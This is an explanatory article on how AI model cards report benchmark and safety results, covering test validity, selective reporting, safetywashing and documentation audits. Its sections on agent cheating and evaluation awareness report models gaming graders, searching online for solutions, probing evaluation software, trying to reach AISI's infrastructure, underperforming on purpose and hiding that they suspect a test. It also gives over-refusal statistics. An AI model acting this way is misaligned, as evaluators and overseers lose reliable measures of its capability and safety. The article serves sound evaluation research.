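| Prepare for contamination | No held-out questions, and no marker text to help developers filter the set out of training data |
| Compare models statistically | Large sample, with several runs and standard deviations |
| Analyse the errors | No analysis |
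| Justify the benchmark's validity | A comparison with older sets, but no account of how school mathematics relates to logical reasoning in general |

Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school mathematics, but that claims about logical reasoning based on it need more support. They also warn that a model's AIME score may not predict how well it copes with large numbers. Students take AIME without calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to handle.

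The review is better evidence about research habits than about the scores in today's model cards. It leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and it ends in 2024, before many current agent tests existed. One expert coded most of the papers alone, and agreement on the 46 papers that two people coded was only moderate (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect). The reviewers also recorded whether a paper defended its benchmark's validity, but a benchmark can be valid even if its paper doesn't defend it.

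Researchers can also test validity with data. Scores should correlate with scores on other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and much less with scores on tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts these two checks to 56 AI benchmarks. In MathArena, model rankings on AIME, HMMT and a Carnegie Mellon University contest had correlations above 0.8, so the three contests seem to measure much the same thing.

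Math contests such as AIME measure skill at finding final answers. GPT-5 averaged 91% on MathArena's four final-answer contests but scored 38% on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where graders mark complete proofs. The Olympiad problems are also harder, so the format does not explain the whole gap. Newer models write proofs well, but nobody could have inferred that from their AIME scores.

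Developers can avoid much of this confusion by naming the task next to the ability in the model card. "Final answers to 30 US school competition problems: 95%" is a narrower claim than "mathematical reasoning: 95%", and developers can then say what evidence supports the broader one.

### Agents that exploit the scoring

With agents, even a realistic task can measure the wrong skill, because the grader usually checks only the result. In the cybersecurity tests of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a model must break into a simulated system and find a "flag", a hidden string of letters and numbers. A model that finds the solution on the internet gets the same flag as one that hacks the system.

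AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as using a shortcut outside the task's scope or against its rules. All five models tried to cheat, though AISI had not prompted them to. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, lists rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with 475 runs per model. The gap between those two models is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but the three OpenAI models, at 11.4% to 14.1%, are too close to rank.

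Models searched for solutions online, attacked systems other than the target, and probed the evaluation software for the answer. One test was impossible to solve because AISI had misconfigured it. In that test, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure.

The rates count attempts, so they don't show how far cheating would have raised the scores. They are also lower bounds, because the language model that reviewed the runs may have missed some cases. For its published capability results, AISI also has people read the transcripts. Asking the model is not enough, because when AISI questioned the models afterwards, they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Their reasoning traces often did not discuss the cheating either.

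Cheating can raise a score substantially. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18 points lower on SWE-bench Pro once it could no longer look up the fixes. Readers can judge the problem if the model card defines cheating, describes how the developer looked for it, and reports the score both with cheated successes counted as successes and with them counted as failures. If 60 of 100 runs succeed and eight of those successes involve cheating, the two scores are 60% and 52%.

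### Measuring evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers can measure it by counting the reasoning traces in which the model mentions a test, by showing the model a conversation and asking whether the conversation is a test, or by looking for patterns in the model's internal activity that are associated with artificial situations. These methods can give widely different results for the same model.

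For Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, AISI measured how often the model recognized tests and how often it disclosed that awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that the model correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. Yet it disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Anyone who saw only the disclosure rates would have thought the model was less aware of tests than its predecessor. The 80% is also hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate, because a model that called every conversation a test would score 100%.

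Apollo Research's September 2026 figure for GPT-6 Astra, 41.1%, is the rate at which the model said it was being tested. The scenarios differed from those used for Opus 4.6, so the figure does not show that Astra recognises tests more often. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports Neo Research's finding that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when they are being evaluated.

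In March 2026, OpenAI published a study of "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone outside the scenario might grade or monitor the model. During one stage of o3's training, the share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. This stage was meant to improve capabilities and came before any safety training, so OpenAI had not taught the model to look for safety tests. Longer reasoning did not explain the increase.

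### Does suspicion change what a model does?

A model can suspect a test and behave as it would have anyway. In the same study, o3's rate of misaligned actions fluctuated during that stage of training but showed no significant net change, even as metagaming became more common. From the end of that stage to release, suspicion and conduct changed in different ways from one scenario to the next:

| Scenario | Metagaming | Misaligned actions |
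|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log to avoid a penalty | 54.9% to 2.7% | 95.2% to 0.7% |
| Underperforming on purpose to avoid an unwanted consequence | 23.5% to 54.5% | 1.7% to 10.8% |

The first row could mean that the model learned to behave well or that it learned to keep its suspicions out of the trace, and OpenAI could not yet tell which. The second row matters for dangerous-capability tests, where a model that underperforms on purpose looks safer than it is.

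To find out whether awareness affects conduct, researchers have to change the awareness and leave the rest of the test alone. They have tried this in several ways:

| Change | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress internal features linked to fake or suspicious content | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Less stated awareness, more misaligned behaviour |
| Add a line saying that the task belongs to a benchmark of agent behaviour | Claude Fable 5.2 | Cheating falls from 34% to 7% |
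| Add the same line | Claude Fable 5.1 | Cheating falls from 57% to 53% |
| Tell the agent that it is being evaluated | Agents in an OpenAI study | No significant change |
| Tell the agent the correct or an incorrect purpose of the test | Agents in the same study | Large shifts in opposite directions |

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes the Sonnet 4.5 experiment from Anthropic's system card. The experiment suggests that the model behaved well partly because the scenarios looked artificial. But suppressing an internal feature can affect a model in other ways, so the experiment does not show how much of the change in behavior came from reduced awareness.

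The Fable results come from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post that its author calls very tentative. They concern one honeypot, a scenario built to tempt a model into cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated in almost none of the post's other honeypots, but it did exploit a flawed grader on an ordinary Terminal-Bench 4.0 task. A low cheating rate on honeypots may therefore be a poor measure of how often a model cheats in ordinary work.

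Hsu and Arnesen (2026) report the last two results in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They also compared six models in safety tests and in comparable production use, where the agents met warnings, restrictions or obstacles in the middle of long tasks. All six did worse in the tests, which therefore made them look less safe than they were in use. The usual concern is the opposite, that models behave better when they suspect a test.

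The gaps were largest in the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. An agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might push past a warning that it would respect in real work. This could also help reconcile the two sets of results, because the line in the Fable experiment mentioned that the benchmark measured behaviour, which hinted at the test's purpose as well as revealing that it was a test.

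A single "awareness rate" on a model card is not enough. For each safety test, the developer should report how it measured awareness, how often the same measure flags real conversations, and how often the model misbehaved in runs where it said it suspected a test and in runs where it didn't. Comparing those runs cannot show that suspicion changed the model's behavior, because an implausible scenario may affect both. An experiment that adds or removes a cue about whether the model is being tested gives better evidence, and the card should include the cue's wording.

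### Simulating real traffic

Developers can avoid many of the signs that a model is being tested by using real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI does this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Researchers take conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply, and an automated grader checks it for misconduct. The researchers use the share of replies with misconduct to forecast the rate after release, and later compare the forecast with the actual rate.

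The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. Models mentioned being tested about as rarely in the simulation as in real use, and much less often than in traditional tests. The simulation was also better at predicting which kinds of misconduct would become more or less common. In 13 cases where the actual rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

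Its forecasts of the rates themselves were less impressive, generally within a factor of two to five of the actual figure. For GPT-5.4, they were no better on average than assuming every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although they did better in most categories where the rate changed substantially. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a form of cheating first seen in GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2.

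Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, such as tools that behaved differently than they would in use. These differences are a particular problem for agents, whose next step depends on the current state of files and websites. The main study also left out business customers, programming agents and conversations with attachments. A sample of ordinary traffic also cannot replace stress tests for rare disasters. The researchers set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misconduct at about three cases per 100,000. Misconduct that occurs once in 100,000 replies would fall below that threshold but still appear 1,000 times in 100 million replies.

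Independent evaluators generally cannot run the simulation on a company's own traffic because user conversations are private, as OpenAI acknowledges. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, were weaker but still informative. A developer can give outsiders something to check by publishing its forecasts in the model card at release and adding the actual rates later, along with the kinds of traffic it left out.

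## How does the choice of benchmarks shape the picture a card gives?

A model card can mislead even if every score in it is accurate, because the developer decides which scores to include. Suppose a tester sends two models the same harmful and harmless requests:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 99% | 95% |
| Harmless requests refused | 20% | 3% |
| Mean of harmful refused and harmless answered | 89.5% | 96% |

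If the card includes only the first row, A looks safer. B has the higher mean score, and A would match it only if harmful requests had about 81% of the weight in the average. If one in every 1,000 requests to a service is harmful, then out of a million requests A would comply with 10 harmful ones and refuse almost 200,000 harmless ones. B would comply with 50 harmful ones and refuse about 30,000 harmless ones.

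*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* found the same pattern in real models, where higher scores on refusal tests tended to go with lower scores on over-refusal tests.

Selecting which benchmarks to report can distort performance tables too. If a developer tests two equally good models on 30 benchmarks, chance alone will put the newer one ahead on about 15. A table showing only ten of those 15 would make the newer model look consistently better.

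### Safety scores that mostly track capability

Scores on some safety benchmarks improve whenever a model becomes more capable, so a developer can present ordinary progress as safety work. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues measured how common such benchmarks were. They scored 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, such as MMLU, and found the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination explained about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then arranged all the safety scores so that higher meant safer, and calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark.

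| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| GPQA, then also used in research on supervising strong models | Answers hard science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Resists the jailbreaks | −31.4% |
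| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks hazardous knowledge | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. The choice of metric could matter as much as the choice of benchmark. The Brier score and the root mean squared calibration error both measure how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, but on MMLU the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while the calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%.

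A safety benchmark can still be useful if its scores correlate highly with capability. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better for its users, whatever caused the improvement. But the developer needs further evidence to credit the improvement to its safety work. Capability can also make a model more dangerous, as the WMDP result suggests. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that GPT-5 may be judged less safe than GPT-2 because, unlike GPT-2, it can help design weapons.

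Ren and colleagues' study predates reasoning models, but later studies support parts of it. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* found that, across 53 models, tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly correlated with capability tests than with each other. One of the bias tests, BBQ, includes a passage in which Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't say. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to reasoning scores than to other bias scores, yet it is often the only bias result reported in commercial releases.

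Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined agent-safety benchmarks using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model labels records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe. R-Judge scores had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU scores when they averaged accuracy on safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 when they measured accuracy on safe records alone. The benchmark's official metric, F1, has a different flaw, because a program that labelled every record "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

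The choice of benchmark could also reverse a ranking. Of the 18 models that completed three of the benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score on AgentHarm, which counts failed attempts at harm as safe, but it was the worst at recognising safe records in R-Judge. The researchers included only a few reasoning models, such as o3-mini, and left DeepSeek-R1 out of the capability comparison because its GPQA answers were unstable. It is therefore uncertain how closely safety scores track capability among reasoning models.

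### Testing many versions and publishing one

Developers also choose which version of a model to publish a score for. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, visitors vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and the site converts the votes into ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta tested 27 private versions there before releasing Llama 4. Meta could see every version's rating and publish only the best.

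If the 27 versions were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would on average be about 20 points above their true level. To test the effect, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

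LMArena, the site's operator, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who picks the best result can benefit from noise alone.

LMArena had a better case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' preprint gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions in one passage, but about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena pointed out that these figures depend on how much variation the researchers assumed. It estimated that 50 tests and 3,000 votes would give a boost of about 11 points, which would fade as users cast new votes. It also said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit several versions.

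Both sides had a stake in the dispute over *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which submits models to LMArena's leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its product. The paper's later conference version kept the finding that undisclosed private testing benefited a few developers.

Picking the best version of a model is sensible when versions really differ in quality, as long as the developer releases the version it picked. Meta released a different version of Llama 4 Maverick from the one on LMArena's leaderboard, which LMArena described as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Meta had labelled the leaderboard version "experimental", but according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, it did not mention that the results did not apply to the freely available model. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes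 Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the team used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

The April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still allows developers to test several unreleased versions and see the results privately. If a developer releases one of them, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public model. These votes should remove most of the effect of luck in the private tests. Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish every score permanently, but the scores of unreleased versions remain private.

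### Benchmarks that disappear between releases

*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) collects the scores that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published on 52 benchmarks. Once a company's models did well on a benchmark, the company tended to report it less often or drop it. The companies also reported few of the same benchmarks, which made their models hard to compare.

When leading developers stop reporting a saturated benchmark, smaller developers' models can become harder to compare with theirs. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no reported scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MMLU or MATH-500, the tests on which Indian models had their strongest results. The paper cautions that developers may omit a test because of saturation, cost or marketing strategy.

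Cards from different developers can also have the same gap. *SLR-Eval* (2026) counted 26 public coding benchmarks in 39 releases from six developers between October 2025 and October 2026. In 24 of these benchmarks, each task specifies in advance what the program should do. According to their public documentation, none of the 26 requires the model to judge whether the requested behaviour is itself sound, as programmers often must.

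It is harder to show that developers leave out results because they are bad. *GardenBench* (2026) describes this as common practice, but outsiders rarely see the missing scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tested for it statistically. The paper estimated models' abilities from benchmarks that developers had apparently optimised for and again from other benchmarks, then compared the gap between the two estimates with the gaps produced by random splits. It found no significant evidence of optimisation or strategic reporting, with an average p-value of 0.22. However, the test could have missed a moderate effect because it had only nine benchmarks in the first group and ten in the second.

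Comparison tables can also include outdated scores for rival models. For example, Epoch AI's corrections to FrontierMath in June 2026 raised every model's score. If a developer compared its own July result with a rival's May result, part of its lead would come from the corrections.

### Social impacts that developers leave to outsiders

Developers' reports leave out some subjects almost entirely. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a study by the EvalEval Coalition of AI evaluation researchers, graded 186 release reports from developers and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. It covered seven social impacts: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of data labellers and content moderators. A report scored 0 on an impact it did not mention and 3 if it described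 the evaluation in enough detail to interpret the result.

Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. The comparison is somewhat unfair to developers, because the researchers searched for outside studies on each impact, while a release report scored 0 for every impact it left out. The grades also measure how detailed a description is, so a thorough description of a poor test could score 3.

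Average scores for environmental reporting fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. Meta described bias tests in detail for its early models but only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Only about 8% of developers' reports covered the working conditions of labellers and moderators.

One of ten interviewees from organisations that develop models said of bias that "it's something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said companies omitted environmental figures to avoid looking bad. Sensitive content, such as hate speech, received the most attention, which interviewees linked to companies' fear for their reputations. Outsiders can test a released model for bias, but if a card omits figures on energy use and labour, only the developer can fully supply them.

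### Performance and safety scores from different versions

Even a well-chosen set of benchmarks is misleading if the scores come from different versions of a model. Training a reasoning model to refuse harmful requests can make it worse at solving problems, an effect known as the safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures this effect on s1.1-7B, a small open model. The researchers trained the model on about 1,000 examples of short, direct refusals, either as written or first reworded by the model in its own style.

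| Version of s1.1-7B | Average on four reasoning tests | Average on three safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| Trained on the original examples | 18.5% | 99.5% |
| Trained on the reworded examples | 48.7% | 96.3% |
| Reworded examples, training only a small set of added weights | 59.2% | 98.7% |

A card that combined the reasoning score from the first row (57.8%) with the safety score from the second (99.5%) would describe a model that doesn't exist. The version in the second row also answered only 49.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, down from 100% before the training.

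The last row shows that developers can sometimes avoid the trade-off. The larger s1.1-32B lost less than the small model, but its reasoning score still fell from 68.4% to 47.0% when trained on the original examples. These results come from small models and simple training methods, so they do not show how large the effect is in commercial models. A reader cannot estimate the effect from the card either, unless both scores come from the released version.

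### When selection is reasonable

No developer can run every benchmark, but cost is a weak excuse for omitting short tests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* reports results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks, with at most 1,000 questions from each. Collecting them took about 1,050 hours of computing on H200 chips, which a major developer could easily afford. Cost is a better reason to omit long agent tasks and tests that need expert graders.

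Saturation is a good reason to remove a test from the main table, but the developer could still list its score in an appendix, where readers could compare smaller models and notice if a new version does worse.

Relevance is the best reason to prefer one benchmark over another, but developers need evidence for it, because a benchmark on the right subject can still be a poor guide to a product's value. A company that sells a coding assistant would report coding benchmarks, but *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) found that the benchmark gains of Claude Fable 5 did not lead the same developers to merge more code into their projects. Five other model upgrades had the same result. The researchers suspect that the older models could already handle most of the tasks developers gave them, and that the benchmarks represented real work poorly. Merged code is an incomplete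 measure of usefulness, since a better model might save time or produce code that is easier to maintain.

### Making the choice checkable

One remedy is to choose the tests before seeing the results. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers publish, in advance, examples of results that would signal a substantial increase in chemical or biological risk. Developers could still revise their interpretation later, but readers would see what had changed. The same approach would work for ordinary benchmarks.

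In the card itself, a developer can state:

- which benchmarks it ran on the released model but did not report, and why
- why it chose each benchmark it did report, with any evidence that the scores predict performance in the intended use
- which benchmarks it dropped since the previous card, with their last scores
- how many versions it tested before choosing one
- which version produced each score
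- the date and source of each rival's score

Developers run many tests during training, so limiting the first item to the released model keeps the list manageable. For a sensitive test, such as one on biological weapons, the developer could name the hazard without revealing the questions. Readers would still have to trust that the list was complete, unless an outside auditor checked it against the developer's test logs.

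## What do published model cards report today?

Leaderboards, comparison sites and news pages soon repeat scores from model cards, often without the conditions under which the developer obtained them. *Evaluation Cards*, published by the EvalEval Coalition in June 2026, includes an audit of about 102,000 public results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The audit checked how much information accompanied each result.

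To decide what to look for, they extracted 730 recommendations from 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewed 12 people who test models or use the results in policy work. They left out anything evaluators don't normally publish, such as trial runs.

### A path for every score

"GPT-5 scores 99.4% on MATH" sounds like a complete claim. But MATH has several versions and subject areas, and more than one organisation has tested GPT-5 on them. The researchers therefore give every score a path with five levels:

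| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A named collection that combines several benchmarks, where there is one | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One test with its own data and scoring | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of the benchmark | Advanced mathematics |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

The path helps when scores disagree. For GPT-5 on MATH-500, the researchers found results from three organisations, from 84.7% on the site LLM Stats to 98.9% at Artificial Analysis. If two such scores also share a split and a metric, the reader can look for the cause of the difference in the test conditions, the model version or chance. But the path has no level for reasoning effort, tools or scaffold, so two scores with the same path may still not be comparable.

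### What the audit found

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the result come with the basic settings needed to rerun it? | 96.5% of 50,461 results lacked at least one |
| How complete is the documentation of the benchmark? | Median of 10.7%, measured against 28 fields |
| How many parties reported a score for the same model and benchmark? | Only one for 98.2% of 49,865 pairs |
| Do different organisations' scores agree? | 94 of 181 groups (51.9%) differed by more than 5% |

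Of the two basic settings, the token limit was missing from 95.6% of all results and the temperature from 93.9%. For agent tests, the researchers also required an evaluation plan and the limits on the run, and no agent result had both of these.

Developers seemed to report basic settings less often than independent evaluators did. For 180 model-benchmark pairs with results from both, the independent results included 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' results included none.

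### How much of the gap comes from the data collection?

The 10.7% figure, which equals three of the 28 fields, is the least informative of the four. Most of the other fields come from a separate project, in which a language model writes a description of each benchmark from its paper and web pages. The researchers had matched these descriptions to only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. A benchmark without a match scores low even if its makers documented it thoroughly.

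The results for GPT-5 show how large this effect is. Of the 118 benchmarks on which someone had tested the model, 64 had a matched description and scored 93% (26 of 28 fields), while the other 54 scored 11%. No benchmark could score higher than 93%, because none had a link to a plan registered in advance or a note on whether the benchmark is still maintained. Two-thirds of all benchmarks had no match, so the median had to fall in the low group.

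Some settings are also missing because of how the researchers collected the data, which came from leaderboards, files from testing software and community contributions. A temperature that a developer mentions only in a PDF can easily be missed this way. The figure of zero for developers is hard to take literally, because Hochlehnert and colleagues were able to compare the temperatures and token limits that developers of small reasoning models had used. Even for a test of GPT-4o with HELM, an open-source harness from Stanford University, the audit's record lists the harness version as "unknown".

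In another way, the check is too lenient, because a result can pass without any mention of reasoning effort.

Outside results are also more common than you would expect from the 98.2% figure, at least on popular benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, 166 of 401 models had scores from two or more organisations. The researchers list FrontierMath as a benchmark where only OpenAI had reported a score for GPT-5, but Epoch AI regularly publishes its own results for OpenAI's models. The collection is therefore missing some independent tests.

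The 51.9% covers a small group of results. When the researchers counted all pairs with several reporters, only 7.2% showed a difference of more than 5%. There were about 900 such pairs but only 181 groups of comparable scores, so the researchers probably counted many pairs as agreeing when their scores could not be compared.

The higher figure also has problems. The 5% threshold is the same for every benchmark and does not account for chance, although a difference of two questions on AIME is 6.7 points. The name-matching software identified the right benchmark in only 77.4% of a sample of 200, so some "disagreements" may be between different tests. In one case, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro and the testing organisation Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in four sizes, and the two organisations may have tested different ones.

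The audit is therefore weak evidence about what developers write in their cards, but much better evidence that test conditions get lost as scores spread, even for recent and prominent results. For example, Newsroom America reported GPT-6.2 Astra's 9-point gain on Terminal-Bench-Science as a new high. OpenAI had listed 64.6% for GPT-6 Astra in September, but Anthropic's November table lists 68.1%. Adding 9 points gives either 73.6% or 77.1%. Only the second exceeds Claude Fable 5.2's 74.6%, so a reader who started from OpenAI's figure would conclude that there was no new high.

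### Three model reports from 2025

To find out what developers disclose, Reed and colleagues read three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They checked every chemical and biological benchmark in the reports against STREAM, a checklist for reporting such tests.

For most benchmarks, two of the three researchers independently judged whether the report satisfied each criterion fully, partly or not at all. All three then met to settle disagreements. They sent their judgements to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalising them. Only one researcher made the first assessment of the Gemini report.

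Of the 23 criteria in their summary, 16 were met at least partly by some report, and eight of those were met fully. These totals combine the best passages from all three reports, and individual tests usually did far worse:

| Report | Test | Criteria met at least partly |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA | 11 of 20 that applied |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude 4 | Best-documented test | 11 of 23 |
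| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best-documented tests | 5 of 19 |

The developers could have fixed many of the gaps by copying one another. For the Virology Capabilities Test, Google DeepMind included confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic included human scores but no intervals. The human scores matter a great deal for a reader who wants to judge the risk. The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, which made the results look like steady progress. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other sources, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and possibly level with them on the other three. (One of the expert scores came from a harder version of the test.)

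No report met the remaining seven criteria. Reed and colleagues single out three of them: giving a sample question, fully describing elicitation, and stating what results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

The most serious omission is the elicitation details, because a low score on a dangerous-capability test means little without them. The second most serious is a statement of what would change the developer's conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for individual benchmarks but did not explain how it would combine results above and below them into a judgement of risk. Without such a rule, a developer can call almost any mixture of results acceptable.

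A sample question is the easiest of the three to provide. The Claude 4 report covers a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons and the steps for making them. Readers can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure, which one redacted example would have shown.

These findings probably make the industry's reporting look better than it was, because Reed and colleagues picked reports that were unusually detailed for their time. They also helped write the checklist they applied, and acknowledge that others could reasonably judge some criteria differently. Their study covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, so it doesn't show how well developers documented anything else.

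### Four results from current documents

The next table covers two performance results and two safety results from July to September 2026, examined in the same way. A dash means that the information is missing from the developer's results table and its general notes.

| | GPT-6 Astra on GPQA Diamond | Claude Fable 5.1 on Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | GPT-5.6 Sol on gore prompts | GPT-6 Astra on computer-use safety |
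|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 96.0% | 65.0% | 0.708 (higher is safer) | 2.4% (lower is safer) |
| Items | — | 2,500 | — | — |
| Settings | Best result at any effort level | Web search, page retrieval and code execution; up to one million tokens | No system-level safeguards | Generic agent harness without OpenAI's usual extra protections |
| Runs and interval | — | Average of five runs | — | — |
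| Grader | — | Claude Opus 4.6 | Check for output that OpenAI's policies forbid | — |
| Contamination | — | Blocked websites and checked transcripts | Prompts based on user conversations | In-house test |
| Outside testers of the same model | UK AISI, Apollo Research | METR | UK AISI, Apollo Research | UK AISI, Apollo Research |

Anthropic's result is the best documented, partly because Anthropic includes ordinary performance benchmarks in its system card. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has no chapter on general performance. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published scores on tests such as GPQA Diamond on the launch page, with footnotes in place of a testing-data section.

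Some of those footnotes are useful. OpenAI explains that it ran ARC-AGI-3 with its own harness, which changes two settings. It reproduces the extra instructions it gave Astra for the programming test FrontierCode. For a health benchmark, it tested the Claude models itself, used GPT-5.4 as the grader and let Claude Opus 5 answer questions that Fable 5.1 refused. It also lists results where Astra scores lower than Fable 5.1, such as Humanity's Last Exam.

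The general note is less helpful. OpenAI reports the maximum score "at any effort", so someone picked the effort level after seeing the results. If a model performed equally well at five effort levels and each score had a standard error of 3 points, the best of the five would be about 3.5 points too high on average. Comparing these scores with those of other companies' models is fair only if those scores were selected the same way.

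Readers can sometimes work out missing details from a score's decimals. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so 187 correct answers would score 94.4% and 188 would score 94.9%. OpenAI lists 94.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which cannot come from a single run through all the questions. OpenAI must have averaged several runs or left some questions out. On FrontierMath Tier 4, the scores for Astra and three Claude models all fit a set of 41 problems, although the full set has 43.

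The same arithmetic works for the safety results in the GPT-5.6 card. All seven models' scores on gore are multiples of 1/65, so the test probably has 65 prompts. The extremism scores fit a test with 53 prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.962 on extremism and the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.981, a difference of one prompt.

OpenAI concludes from the table that the GPT-5.6 models perform about as well as their predecessors, "with the exception of gore". The gore scores look like this if the test does have 65 prompts and each model answered every prompt once:

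| Model | Score | Acceptable answers | Change from GPT-5.5, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.800 | 52 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.708 | 46 | −9 points (−24 to +6) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.600 | 39 | −20 points (−35 to −5) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.585 | 38 | −22 points (−37 to −6) |

The two smaller models are very probably worse than GPT-5.5. The decline for Sol, the flagship, could be due to chance, though a paired comparison might show whether it is. OpenAI has the data for that comparison and could have added a column to the table for the number of prompts.

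The same card reports much better statistics a few paragraphs later. OpenAI replayed real conversations, as in the study by Williams and colleagues, to forecast how forbidden content would change from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. Two of the forecast changes were statistically significant. Sexual content that breaks OpenAI's rules would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and poor responses on mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI also disclosed that it used a 10% significance level without correcting for multiple comparisons, so readers can take into account that testing ten categories this way would produce about one false alarm on average.

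### Improvements since 2025

Developers now publish more about how reasoning effort affects performance, though not consistently. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card shows performance curves across effort levels instead of single scores, and DeepSeek's technical report for the open-weight model V4.1-Flash also covers several levels. But OpenAI returned to reporting a single maximum for the launch of GPT-6 Astra two months later.

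Model cards also now link tests to conclusions more clearly. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) sorts its biological tests by the decision they inform. One group helps determine whether the model has reached the company's "High" capability level, another helps determine whether it has reached "Critical", and a third group is only informational.

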